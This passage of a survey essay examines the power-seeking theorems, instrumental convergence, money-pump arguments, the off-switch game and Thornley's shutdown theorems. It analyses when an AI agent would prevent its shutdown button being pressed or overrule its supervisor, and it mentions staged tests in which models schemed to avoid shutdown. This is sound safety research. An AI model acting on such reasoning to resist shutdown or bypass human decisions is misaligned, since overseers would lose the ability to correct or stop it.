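The second reply is better. Real goals concern features of outcomes, such as how many patients recover, and the nine flocks do not differ in any such feature. If the agent values all nine alike, they count as one end state, and their share falls back to a quarter. But the defender must then treat the other end states the same way. If the agent cares only about curing a disease, and the disease is cured in all three of the others, they also count as one, and the harmless option is best in half of the assignments. In the same world, then, the harmless option can be best in a quarter, a half or three quarters of the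 assignments, depending on which differences matter to the agent, and the theorems do not specify which do.

Turner and Tadepalli describe a similar reversal themselves. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions. Suppose only climbing down the ladder avoids death. If rewards attach to actions, climbing down is best for one assignment in five, and most agents die. If rewards attach to where the player ends up, most agents climb down and live. Turner and Tadepalli consider the second way of counting more relevant because people want systems they can direct towards outcomes. This reason is sensible, but it comes from knowledge of what developers want, not from the mathematics.

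### Values that an agent could have had

Thorstad's last challenge is about the swapping itself. Suppose an agent has a reward function that makes shutdown best. Most reassignments of its rewards would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the rewards it has. The other assignments matter only if it could easily have had one of them.

Thorstad gives the example of his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives somebody who would rob her, but it does not follow that Thorstad was lucky to turn out as he did. Adding blackmail and murder as options produces many more swaps that favour crime, but it makes him no more likely to commit a crime. He expects the same to hold for a superintelligent system that has learned reasonably well from reasonably good training.

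Thorstad's 2024 working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, made the related complaint that the theorems leave out the designers. They describe what would happen if nobody used judgement in choosing a system's goals, so they show at most that somebody should use it. This was one of five challenges in the working paper, three of which do not appear under their own names in the 2026 version. The other two missing challenges are that the agents in these models are wise enough to defeat humanity but foolish enough to be described by simple reinforcement learning, and that they lack moral understanding and motivation. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis would answer both by saying that a system can understand morality well and not care about it. That is possible, but it does not show what trained systems will be like.

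A defender of the theorems can still say that training sometimes fails, and that the count describes what to expect when it does. But this concedes that almost everything depends on how often training fails and in what way. Suppose that developers give 95% of their systems the intended goals, including a willingness to shut down, and that the other 5% end up with random goals. If there are three alternatives to shutdown, three quarters of the failures avoid it, which is 3.75% of all systems. If there are 999, nearly all the failures avoid it, which is just under 5% of all systems. Increasing the number of alternatives more than three hundredfold therefore raises the total by only a third, whereas halving the failure rate halves it. The staged tests in which models schemed to avoid being shut down are thus more relevant than any count, however one interprets them.

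### Ngo, Turner and the spherical cow

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a more basic objection in an online exchange with Turner about early versions of this work. Ngo thought it was misguided to study optimal policies at all. A human who was optimal for reproduction might be born already knowing an enormous amount, but that doesn't help predict what actual people do.

Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge on an optimal policy, though he conceded that the proofs he knew of cover methods that store every state in a table, which nobody uses for real problems. He added that optimal behaviour is the right place to start because it is the easier case. Ngo answered that almost none of the substantial proofs carry over to methods that approximate instead of using a table, so they cover almost none of the agents that matter. He also argued that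 an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computing power, and that one can understand an imperfect system without understanding a perfect one. For example, he knew almost nothing about perfect play in the video game StarCraft, but he was confident that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

Turner compared himself to someone who explains how a spherical cow would roll downhill and is told that real cows aren't spheres. He argued that starting with the sphere and then working out which differences matter is better than refusing to think about spherical cows.

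Ngo answered that simplicity does not make an abstraction useful, and that some abstractions leave people understanding less than before. He thought that Turner's model described a different phenomenon, not just that it was inaccurate. AIXI, the ideal learning agent that Hutter defined, is brute-force search, which looks like intelligence when computing power is infinite. An optimal policy in a table is a cheat sheet, not a skill. In Ngo's version of the analogy, Turner could model the cow as a sphere only by making it infinitely heavy, so the model actually predicted that the cow would swallow the hill, though it seemed to predict that the cow would roll down it.

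This is a more serious charge than the usual complaint about idealizations, because adding realistic detail to a model of the wrong thing does not help. Turner agreed that researchers should be more critical of their abstractions, and he offered an argument that doesn't assume optimality. He admitted that even if some convoluted series of actions would turn an agent into a god, it would be bad reasoning to conclude that a superintelligent agent would carry it out, since it might never discover the series. But people can already see that staying switched on serves most goals better, so a superintelligent agent could see it too. Similarly, Turner couldn't tell how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he knew that Kasparov would not let him win in two moves.

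That answers the objection to optimality fairly well, but it doesn't answer Ngo's other objection, which is close to Thorstad's last challenge. This objection is that the goals an agent learns are what matter, and they may be very different from a reward function. Training may easily produce networks that follow rules and rarely produce ones that plan for outcomes, in which case agents could do well under almost any reward function without ever seeking power. Turner accepted that this was important, but he still doubted that his theory made anyone reason worse.

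Turner later changed his mind about optimal policies. In a note added to the exchange, he wrote that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening to him was a serious error that had made his own work much less useful. He still thought the theorems had interesting implications, but for agents with a utility function of their own, defined over the concepts they use in planning, and not for optimal policies under a reward function.

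Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, went further and called himself "an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", citing his two papers on power. He was criticising a different counting argument, that AI systems will probably scheme against their developers because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honesty. He repeated a reply based on networks that learn addition. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million addition problems that pair two numbers of up to four digits, and networks trained like this learn to add. Yet counting functions would lead one to expect the network to fail on new sums, because almost every function that gets those 992 right gets nearly all the others wrong.

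In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a reader objected that people who make counting arguments about scheming do not usually endorse counting functions. They may instead mean counting the settings of a network's parameters, which is a better guide to what training will find. Turner replied that nobody understands those settings well enough to do the count. The power-seeking theorems are even further from such a count, because they permute rewards and do not represent the network at all.

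Ngo's own case for expecting AI systems to seek power relies instead on how they are trained. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which he co-wrote, argues that a capable system with the wrong goals would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. That behaviour would earn high rewards, so training would reinforce the goals that motivated it. Once the system noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. The argument assumes that a system can acquire such goals, and know that it is being supervised, before training has corrected it. Researchers can look for such goals and knowledge in the systems they train, but not for the permutations used in the theorems.

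## Decision-tree models of whether power is useful for most goals

Turner and colleagues restated Bostrom's thesis as a claim about reward functions. The philosophers Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney restated it using decision theory, which does not require an agent that collects a reward at every step. Both choose the agent's goals at random and then ask which choices the agent becomes more likely to make. Gallow concludes that the thesis is mostly false but has some grains of truth. Tarsney concludes that at least one of those grains of truth is important. They differ because they formalized the thesis in different ways, not because either made a mistake.

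### An agent with random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires nobody knows. A "world" in his model is one way that everything could turn out, and a number for each world measures how well it would satisfy her desires. Sia chooses the action with the highest expected utility. For the sake of argument, Gallow grants that unless somebody designs her desires carefully, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. The draw has to meet three conditions:

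- We expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well.
- A world is as likely to beat that expectation by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

Gallow proves that Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of two actions with different consequences when she faces a one-off choice between them. For example, if her only choice is between robbing a bank and dancing the Macarena, she is as likely to prefer one as the other.

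With three or more actions, a bias can appear. Suppose the numbers for all worlds come from the same bell curve. One action leads to one world for certain, and each of the other two is a coin toss between two further worlds. The average of two random numbers tends to lie nearer the middle than a single random number does, so the certain action is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. It is best about 37% of the time, compared with about 32% for each of the others. Gallow proves that, with draws from a bell curve, Sia becomes more likely to choose an action the less it leaves to chance. But the certain action can't be her favourite more than half of the time, because she is as likely to prefer any one rival to it as the reverse.

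Series of choices produce two more biases. One is that Sia tends to prefer choices that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes, today's is her favourite in one case in ten, so she waits in the other nine.

She is also more likely than not to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. Changing her desires leads to one world. Keeping them lets her choose between two others, and the better of those two beats the first in two cases out of three. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But his result concerns the odds in particular decisions and does not imply that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing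 Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require this.

### Why Gallow finds no drive for power

None of these biases favours power in the ordinary sense. An agent that makes itself more intelligent can't easily predict what it will choose afterwards, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. Exterminating humanity might also leave a great deal to chance, because the outcome would depend on how people fought back.

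Keeping choices open is also different from staying alive. Gallow has Sia choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, which kills her with probability one in six and otherwise offers her the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so Sia is more likely to choose it when her desires are random. Even if the game lasts at most two rounds and her desires are drawn from a bell curve, she plays in the first round about 64% of the time. This is because her desire for death is drawn at random like her desire for any other outcome, so she might happen to like it.

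Gallow adds that one choice can be more likely than another even when both are unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either.

When Gallow posted an earlier version online (*Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]*), a reader objected that his models contain no actions that resemble gaining resources or technology. The reader proposed a model in which 1,000 numbers describe the state of the world and change over a million steps. The agent can spend the early steps gathering resources and improving its predictions, then use them to control those numbers. The reader thought it clear that most random goals would favour gathering first. Gallow answered that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in such a decision. He asked critics who disliked his probability distribution over desires which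 one they would use instead.

Gallow shows that, for most of the items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which Sia, the agent in his model, is no more likely to pursue them than not. This refutes a thesis about all decisions, but Bostrom's thesis was about a wide range of them. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face, so we can't use his model to determine how wide the range is.

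### Tarsney's decision trees

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some forks, chance determines it at the rest, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies which branch the agent will choose at each fork it controls. Each strategy produces a lottery, which is a list of the probabilities of reaching each outcome. At every position in the tree, there is a set of lotteries the agent can still bring about, and Tarsney defines having more power as having a larger set.

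In Tarsney's model, an agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random. Tarsney imposes three conditions on the draw. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how likely an assignment is. No range of utility functions can be ruled out in advance. And the probability that the agent is indifferent among all outcomes must be zero, since such an agent would have no goals. Unlike Gallow, he does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

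Now let the agent choose between two branches, one of which leads to a more powerful position in some defined sense. Tarsney distinguishes three grades of convergence:

- **Weak:** a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other.
- **Strict:** it is more likely to choose the more powerful position.
- **Absolute:** it chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

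In each case, the claim has to hold for every draw that meets the three conditions.

### Four ways to have more power

Suppose a robot gardener will fill a field with roses, tulips or lilies, but must first enter one of two sheds. The small shed contains rose and tulip seeds, and the large shed contains all three kinds. The robot can do everything from the large shed that it can do from the small one, a relation Tarsney calls inclusion. If the robot likes lilies best, as it does in a third of cases, it enters the large shed. Otherwise both sheds are equally good, and it tosses a coin. A robot with random preferences therefore enters the large shed two thirds of the time, which illustrates Tarsney's proof that power as inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

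A stronger relation, interiority, requires the more powerful position to extend the agent's possibilities in every direction. Suppose the small shed contains only an unmarked packet, which is equally likely to grow into any of the three flowers. The large shed contains a labelled packet for each flower. Each label is right 80% of the time, and each of the other two flowers comes up 10% of the time. The large shed lets the robot do better whichever flower it prefers. Tarsney proves that power as interiority is absolutely convergent, because an agent that prefers any outcome to any other can always find a better option in the larger set.

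Real choices are rarely like this, since most actions rule out something that others leave open. Tarsney therefore also compares positions that lead to different outcomes. If the small shed has only roses and the large one has tulips and lilies, neither shed's contents include the other's. But swapping the names of roses and tulips would make the small shed's contents part of the large shed's. This relation is permuted inclusion, and Turner's theorems rely on the same kind of swap.

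Power is only weakly convergent, meaning that a robot is sometimes no more likely to choose the option that confers more of it. In a version of Tarsney's counterexample that uses flowers, a small shed has one packet, which yields roses with probability 1/2, tulips with 1/3 and lilies with 1/6. A large shed has two packets. The first yields roses with probability 1/3 and tulips with 1/2, the second yields roses with 1/6 and tulips with 2/3, and both yield lilies with 1/6. The large shed confers more power because its first packet matches the small shed's with roses and tulips swapped, and it has a second packet as well. Yet a robot is equally likely to enter either shed, since robots that prefer roses to tulips choose the small one and robots that prefer tulips choose the large one. The second packet doesn't change this, because it appeals only to robots that prefer tulips, which would choose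 the large shed for its first packet anyway.

| Sense of "more power" | What the more powerful position offers | What Tarsney proves |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | all the other's lotteries, and others too | strict convergence |
| Interiority | lotteries that surround the other's on every side | absolute convergence |
| Permuted inclusion | all the other's lotteries after relabelling, and others too | weak convergence |
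| Permuted interiority | lotteries that surround the other's after relabelling | strict convergence |

### Is the thesis trivial on these definitions?

Gallow warns that some definitions of power make "power is useful" a tautology. If power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then it is bound to be useful, but only in the way that free birthday candles are, and nobody infers from their usefulness that superintelligent machines will collect them.

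Tarsney replies that his definitions do not refer to the agent's own ends, and that an elementary result can still be interesting. One of his reasons is that the more powerful position can be strictly better for the agent, so the agent may give something up or take risks to reach it. A tautology about free abilities would not imply this. Suppose the robot gardener assigns a utility of 1 to its favourite flower, 0.5 to the next and 0 to the last. The unmarked packet then has an expected utility of 0.5, and the best labelled packet 0.85. The robot would accept up to a 41% risk of ending up with its least favourite flower in order to enter the large shed.

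His other reason is that the definitions cover several of the specific goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, so survival gives it the one lottery it would face by dying, plus others. Free information can't shrink the set of available lotteries, a point Tarsney relates to a theorem of I. J. Good's. Money, energy and computing power help with so many projects that they may come close to interiority.

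This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, but it moves most of the difficulty into the bridge premises. The mathematics is simple, and the informative claim is that money or survival in the real world enlarges an agent's options in the required way. For example, whether a surviving agent could still bring about every outcome that its death would make possible depends on what would happen after it died. If engineers would respond to a system's shutdown by building a better successor, the system can't produce the same result by staying switched on and doing nothing. Tarsney acknowledges that these applications involve some idealization, most of all for resources.

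### Choices that no ranking settles

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that any ranking that covers every pair fails to be even weakly convergent. This rules out filling the gaps with a numerical measure, such as an agent's ability to bring about an event, averaged over all possible events.

His proof describes two positions that appeal to different temperaments. With four possible outcomes, the agent in the first position can rule out one, which leaves each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. In the second position, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6.

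An agent that is easy to please assigns utility 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. Its expected utility is 1 in the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome, and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other three, so its expected utility is 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. If most agents are easy to please, a random agent will probably choose the first position, which protects it from the worst outcome. If most are hard to please, it will probably choose the second, which gives it a better chance of the best outcome. Tarsney's conditions allow both possibilities, so neither position is more powerful in a sense that predicts what an agent will do.

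A stronger assumption about how the utilities are drawn removes the ambiguity, but the result then depends on that assumption. If each utility is independent and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the agent is equally likely to choose either position. Turner's measure of power likewise can't be calculated for any state until someone specifies how likely the various rewards are.

### Agents within reach of absolute power

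Tarsney thinks the gaps matter less for very capable agents. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than absolute power for an expected utility maximizer, however easy or hard it is to please. Nobody is likely to have absolute power in practice, but expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

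If a superintelligent system had a good chance of gaining that much control, we could therefore more easily predict that it would try, even without knowing its goals. If it were one of many comparably powerful agents, none of which could hope to dominate, Tarsney thinks we might learn relatively little from the fact that power is a convergent goal. The prediction thus depends on how much more powerful AI systems will become than everyone else.

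Whether an agent would seek absolute power also depends on what it would have without taking the risk. Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and a failed attempt leads to the worst. An agent whose prospects without the attempt are worth 0.2 would try if its chance of success were above 20%, while one whose prospects are worth 0.95 would need a chance above 95%. Tarsney agrees that the most interesting calculation would concern an agent with a limited chance of success and a high cost of failure. That calculation would, he says, need a well-motivated distribution of utility functions, which he does not offer. He also points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be enough to concern someone worried about catastrophe.

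An agent can have absolute power without taking anything from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who would each accept any topping another proposed, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. He finds it plausible that power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the proof to others. Without that proof, his results support the claim that agents will pursue power, but not yet Thorstad's stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity.

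### Must an advanced AI maximize expected utility?

Gallow and Tarsney both assume an agent that maximizes expected utility. The usual defence is that anyone could exploit an agent that didn't. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to carrots, and carrots to apples, and will pay a penny for each trade up. After three trades, it has the fruit it started with and three fewer pennies. Philosophers call this a money pump. Defenders add that developers and competition will weed out incompetent systems, so advanced AI will not be open to such schemes and will behave like a maximizer. Yudkowsky adds in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) that even if a superior machine were still going in circles in some way too subtle for us to see, it might make sense for us to model it as coherent.

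Elliott Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorem behind this argument does not exist. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent's preferences fit the expected utility model if and only if they satisfy four conditions. It does not mention exploitation. Showing that every agent that violates a condition can be exploited requires a money pump against each of them, and each pump rests on its own assumptions. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the supposed theorem precisely and proves it false in general.

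Thornley concentrates on completeness, the condition that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still have none if a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap rather than indifference, because someone who was indifferent would prefer the egg once the dollar was added.

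Such a person can be vulnerable to a money pump. They might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. They can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down, so after giving up the egg and the dollar, they keep the album. This never requires them to act against a preference, since they never preferred the egg to the album.

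Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) rejects the similar idea that agents can rationally avoid exploitation by resolutely sticking to a plan. But Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while Thornley is asking what an advanced AI system will do. It is hard to see why training would remove a simple policy that has no downside for the agent and protects it completely from exploitation.

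Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the pump for completeness works when the aim is to model behaviour, but he finds a gap in the argument for continuity, another of the four conditions. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it will pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest chance of a particular disaster. This doesn't guarantee a loss, though it may look foolish, and Gustafsson too found only something close to a money pump for continuity.

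Bales also doubts that advanced AI would avoid all exploitation. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce the circular preferences that money pumps exploit. Immunity to money pumps matters little unless someone is likely to try one, and a person who wants to cheat an AI system can lie to it or threaten it instead. Full immunity would also take computing power and training effort that developers could use for other abilities. Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation may push AI systems towards expected utility maximization, but not necessarily very close to it.

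His last objection is the most relevant to the models in this section. Even if we knew that a system maximized expected utility, we could infer nothing about its behaviour from that alone, because every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function. The agent that trades in circles may value a carrot now, a banana in a minute and an apple after that. The assumption is informative only if we narrow the utility functions to those that AI systems are likely to have, and that requires knowledge of actual AI systems.

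Tarsney is sceptical of the money pump argument and does not rely on it. Part of his case also seems to hold without full expected utility theory. If one position surrounds another in the sense of interiority, then for every lottery in the smaller set, the larger set contains one that moves some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. An agent with preferential gaps would still have reason to choose the larger set if it prefers some outcome to another and plans ahead. The assumption that trained systems plan for outcomes in this way is less secure.

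### Which thesis did Bostrom mean?

The objection that every behaviour maximizes something also explains much of the difference between Gallow and Tarsney. Tarsney's inclusion and interiority apply only if the agent can reach the same outcome by both branches. Gallow thinks a real-world agent may care about how it reached an outcome. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to disempower humanity, even if the interruption would yield more digits in the end.

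In the original gardener example, if "roses from the small shed" and "roses from the large shed" count as different outcomes, the small shed offers two outcomes and the large shed offers three others. A random robot then enters the large shed in three fifths of cases instead of two thirds. The certainty in the example with labelled packets also disappears, because some robots will dislike the large shed itself. Tarsney accepts that an aversion to seeking power would rule out absolute convergence. He expects the weaker grades of convergence to hold, since an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it.

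The two models largely agree when outcomes are described this way. Gallow's bias towards waiting for more prizes is a case of Tarsney's permuted inclusion, because today's prize can be relabelled as one of the later prizes. Both models imply a bias towards larger menus, other things being equal, but neither shows that an AI system gets a larger menu by taking over a power station.

Bostrom's sentence leaves open whether an outcome includes the steps leading to it, how to draw the goals and how to weigh the situations. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it also needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Depending on how philosophers fill these gaps, they can validly prove either that power is always attractive or that the odds are even. Thorstad takes Gallow's work to show that nobody can derive a dangerous kind of power-seeking without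 substantive assumptions about the agents. Tarsney's positive results are compatible with this, since he does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

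## The off-switch game and theorems about shutdown

The theorems about power concern how many possible goals would give an agent a reason to stay switched on. A designer wants to know whether an agent can lack this reason and still do useful work. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an encouraging answer for a robot that is unsure what people want. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley) gives a discouraging one for useful agents that meet some harmless-looking conditions. Both sets of proofs are valid, so the different answers must come from different assumptions.

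### A robot that is unsure what you want

The off-switch game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action but does not know its value, *U*, to the human. It can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to maximize value for her.

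Suppose the robot is deciding whether to clear out a client's attic. There is an 80% chance that the attic holds only junk, in which case clearing it is worth 10 to her, and a 20% chance that it holds things she treasures, in which case clearing it is worth −20. The client knows which it is.

| Robot's choice | Junk (80%) | Treasures (20%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the attic at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
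| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the client | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The general proof is short. A human who always chooses correctly allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so deferring yields *U* or 0, whichever is greater. That is never less than *U* and never less than 0. The same must then be true of the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average weighted by the robot's probabilities. The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two choices. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

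Even a very confident robot does better by deferring, but the advantage shrinks. If the chance of junk rises to 99%, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9. A robot that is certain of junk gains nothing by deferring, and it won't defer if it thinks the client might make a mistake.

The result also requires the robot to treat her decision as evidence about *U*. If it assumed the switch went off at random, it would have no reason to leave the switch alone.

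### Free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that I. J. Good, who also described the intelligence explosion, published in 1967. Good considers someone who has to choose an action and can first find out, at no cost, which of several possibilities is true. He proves that

Σ p(E) × max EU(action given E) ≥ max EU(action)

where *E* ranges over the possible findings, *p*(*E*) is the probability of each, and EU is expected utility. The right side is the value of choosing the best action now. The left side is the average value of choosing the best action after learning the answer. It can't be lower, because whatever the agent learns, it can still take the action that it would have taken in ignorance. It is higher if some finding would change the agent's choice.

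Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, that the act of learning does not itself reduce utility or change the agent's options or utilities, and that the agent is certain it will update by conditionalization. Under this standard rule, the new probability of a claim is its old probability given the evidence.

If the client never makes mistakes, her decision is free and reliable evidence about the attic, and a robot that learned her decision would follow it anyway. Deferring to her then has the same value as learning what she decided, and the off-switch theorem looks like a special case of Good's theorem.

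### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose that the client chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whatever the attic holds. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

Acting at once is still worth 4, so the robot stops deferring once *e* exceeds one third.

The kind of mistake the client makes also matters. If she never allows a bad clearance but forbids more than half of the good ones, deferring is worth less than 4 and the robot overrules her. If she approves everything, deferring is worth exactly 4, so the robot loses nothing by asking. The robot is therefore more inclined to bypass an overcautious supervisor than a careless one, a design that a safety engineer would be unlikely to choose.

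Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already dropped the assumption of a perfect human in the second half of their paper. They assume that she errs more often when little is at stake, and that the robot's beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to defer is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly she responds to what is at stake. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. When the second term is larger, the robot doesn't defer. The paper's example is an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child a big red off switch.

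A designer could strengthen the robot's incentive to allow shutdown by making it less sure of what the human wants than its evidence warrants, but this would also make the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants, which they call an important limitation.

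Later papers further relax the assumptions about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) assumes the human has limited rationality and similarly concludes that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what she wants and knows she is irrational.

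*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human can see everything relevant. A perfectly rational human might stop the robot because she doesn't know that the boxes it has just looked into are empty. Giving either player more information can make the robot defer either more or less often.

### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

In all these versions, the robot's beliefs about human preferences are at least reasonable. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, drops that assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot works out a person's goals from her behaviour.)

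Suppose that a programmer's sign error makes the robot count the loss of the client's treasures as +20 instead of −20. The robot now believes that clearing the attic is worth either 10 or 20. If it thinks that the client errs 1% of the time, it values acting at once at 12 and deferring at 11.88, so it doesn't ask. If she told it to stop anyway, it would conclude that she had made a mistake. It is still uncertain about her preferences, but it considers no possibility in which she is right to stop it.

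In Carey's example, 10% of robots have such an error, and in half of those cases the human loses 50. Her expected loss is 2.5, while the most she can gain from the game is 2, so she does worse than if she had never played, whatever instructions she gives. Adding an instruction to shut down doesn't help if the robot decides whether to follow it. If its code forces it to obey, she can get an expected 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the instruction applies.

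People want an off switch for when everything else has gone wrong. A robot that respects the switch only if its designers correctly specified the range of possible human values therefore fails when people need the switch most. Carey concludes that the off-switch theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". This seems to me the most damaging of the replies, because misspecifying that range is such an ordinary mistake.

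*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate about such disobedience. Smitha Milli and colleagues treated it as a feature, because a robot that knows better should not follow mistaken orders, while Carey treated it as a bug. The example of the toddler in the car supports the view of Milli and colleagues, and the sign error supports Carey's, but a robot with a sign error has the same reasons to think it knows better as a robot without one.

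Neth's objections do not need a programming error. He drops three assumptions, one at a time:

- **The robot maximizes expected utility.** Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and others allow imprecise probabilities. Agents that follow them sometimes turn down free information, for example because it might mislead them.
- **The robot is certain that it will conditionalize.** Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a sensible machine would allow for its own malfunctions. With any such doubt, there are decisions in which maximizing expected utility means refusing to learn.
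- **The human's decision reveals what she really prefers.** The robot may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself.

To illustrate the last of these, Neth adapts an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking a hotel for Alice and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. The expected value is 40 if Rob books at once and 40.5 if Rob defers to an infallible Alice. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking.

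Rob still satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem. If the error rate is 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7, but hearing Alice's answer and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. The analogy with Good's theorem is looser than it first appears, because deferring gives Rob information without letting Rob decide how to use it. An agent can therefore value learning and still refuse to defer.

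The threshold is so low because Alice has little to lose. Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 99% and −10,000 with probability 1%. Acting without permission has an expected value of about −90, so a robot that knows these odds will never do it. It will defer if the human errs less than about 9% of the time, and otherwise switch itself off. The model is therefore more reassuring when a disaster is possible than in the hotel example, provided that the robot assigns the disaster a high enough probability.

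Neth's main complaint is about that proviso. The game was supposed to spare designers the hopeless task of writing down exactly what people want. If the robot's deference depends on its initial probabilities, designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard. He sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI will be beneficial. Interesting guarantees need strong assumptions, which may not hold for real systems, and very little follows from assumptions weak enough to apply widely. He allows that some assumptions may be strong enough to yield interesting guarantees and still hold for real systems.

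### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley starts from the shutdown problem, which Nate Soares and colleagues posed in 2015. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He models a trained agent as having preferences over trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, and over lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories.

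The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. These actions affect only the probability that the button is pressed. The first theorem assumes that the agent meets six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|
| Option set independence | Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. |
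| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. |
| Backward induction | It predicts what it would do next and takes that into account now. |
| Better chances | It prefers a higher chance of whichever prospect it prefers. |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | It doesn't care if probability moves between prospects it finds equally good. |
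| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | It doesn't care in itself whether it interfered with the button. |

Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press. Suppose the agent values running at 10 and shutting down at 4, and the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone. Leaving it alone then has an expected value of 7, while interfering to cut the chance to 10% has an expected value of 9.4.

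This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem shows that such agents are rare if we also assume completeness, which rules out preferential gaps like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. For example, an agent that looks for facts may have a short run or a long one, and may find zero to five facts in either. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer.

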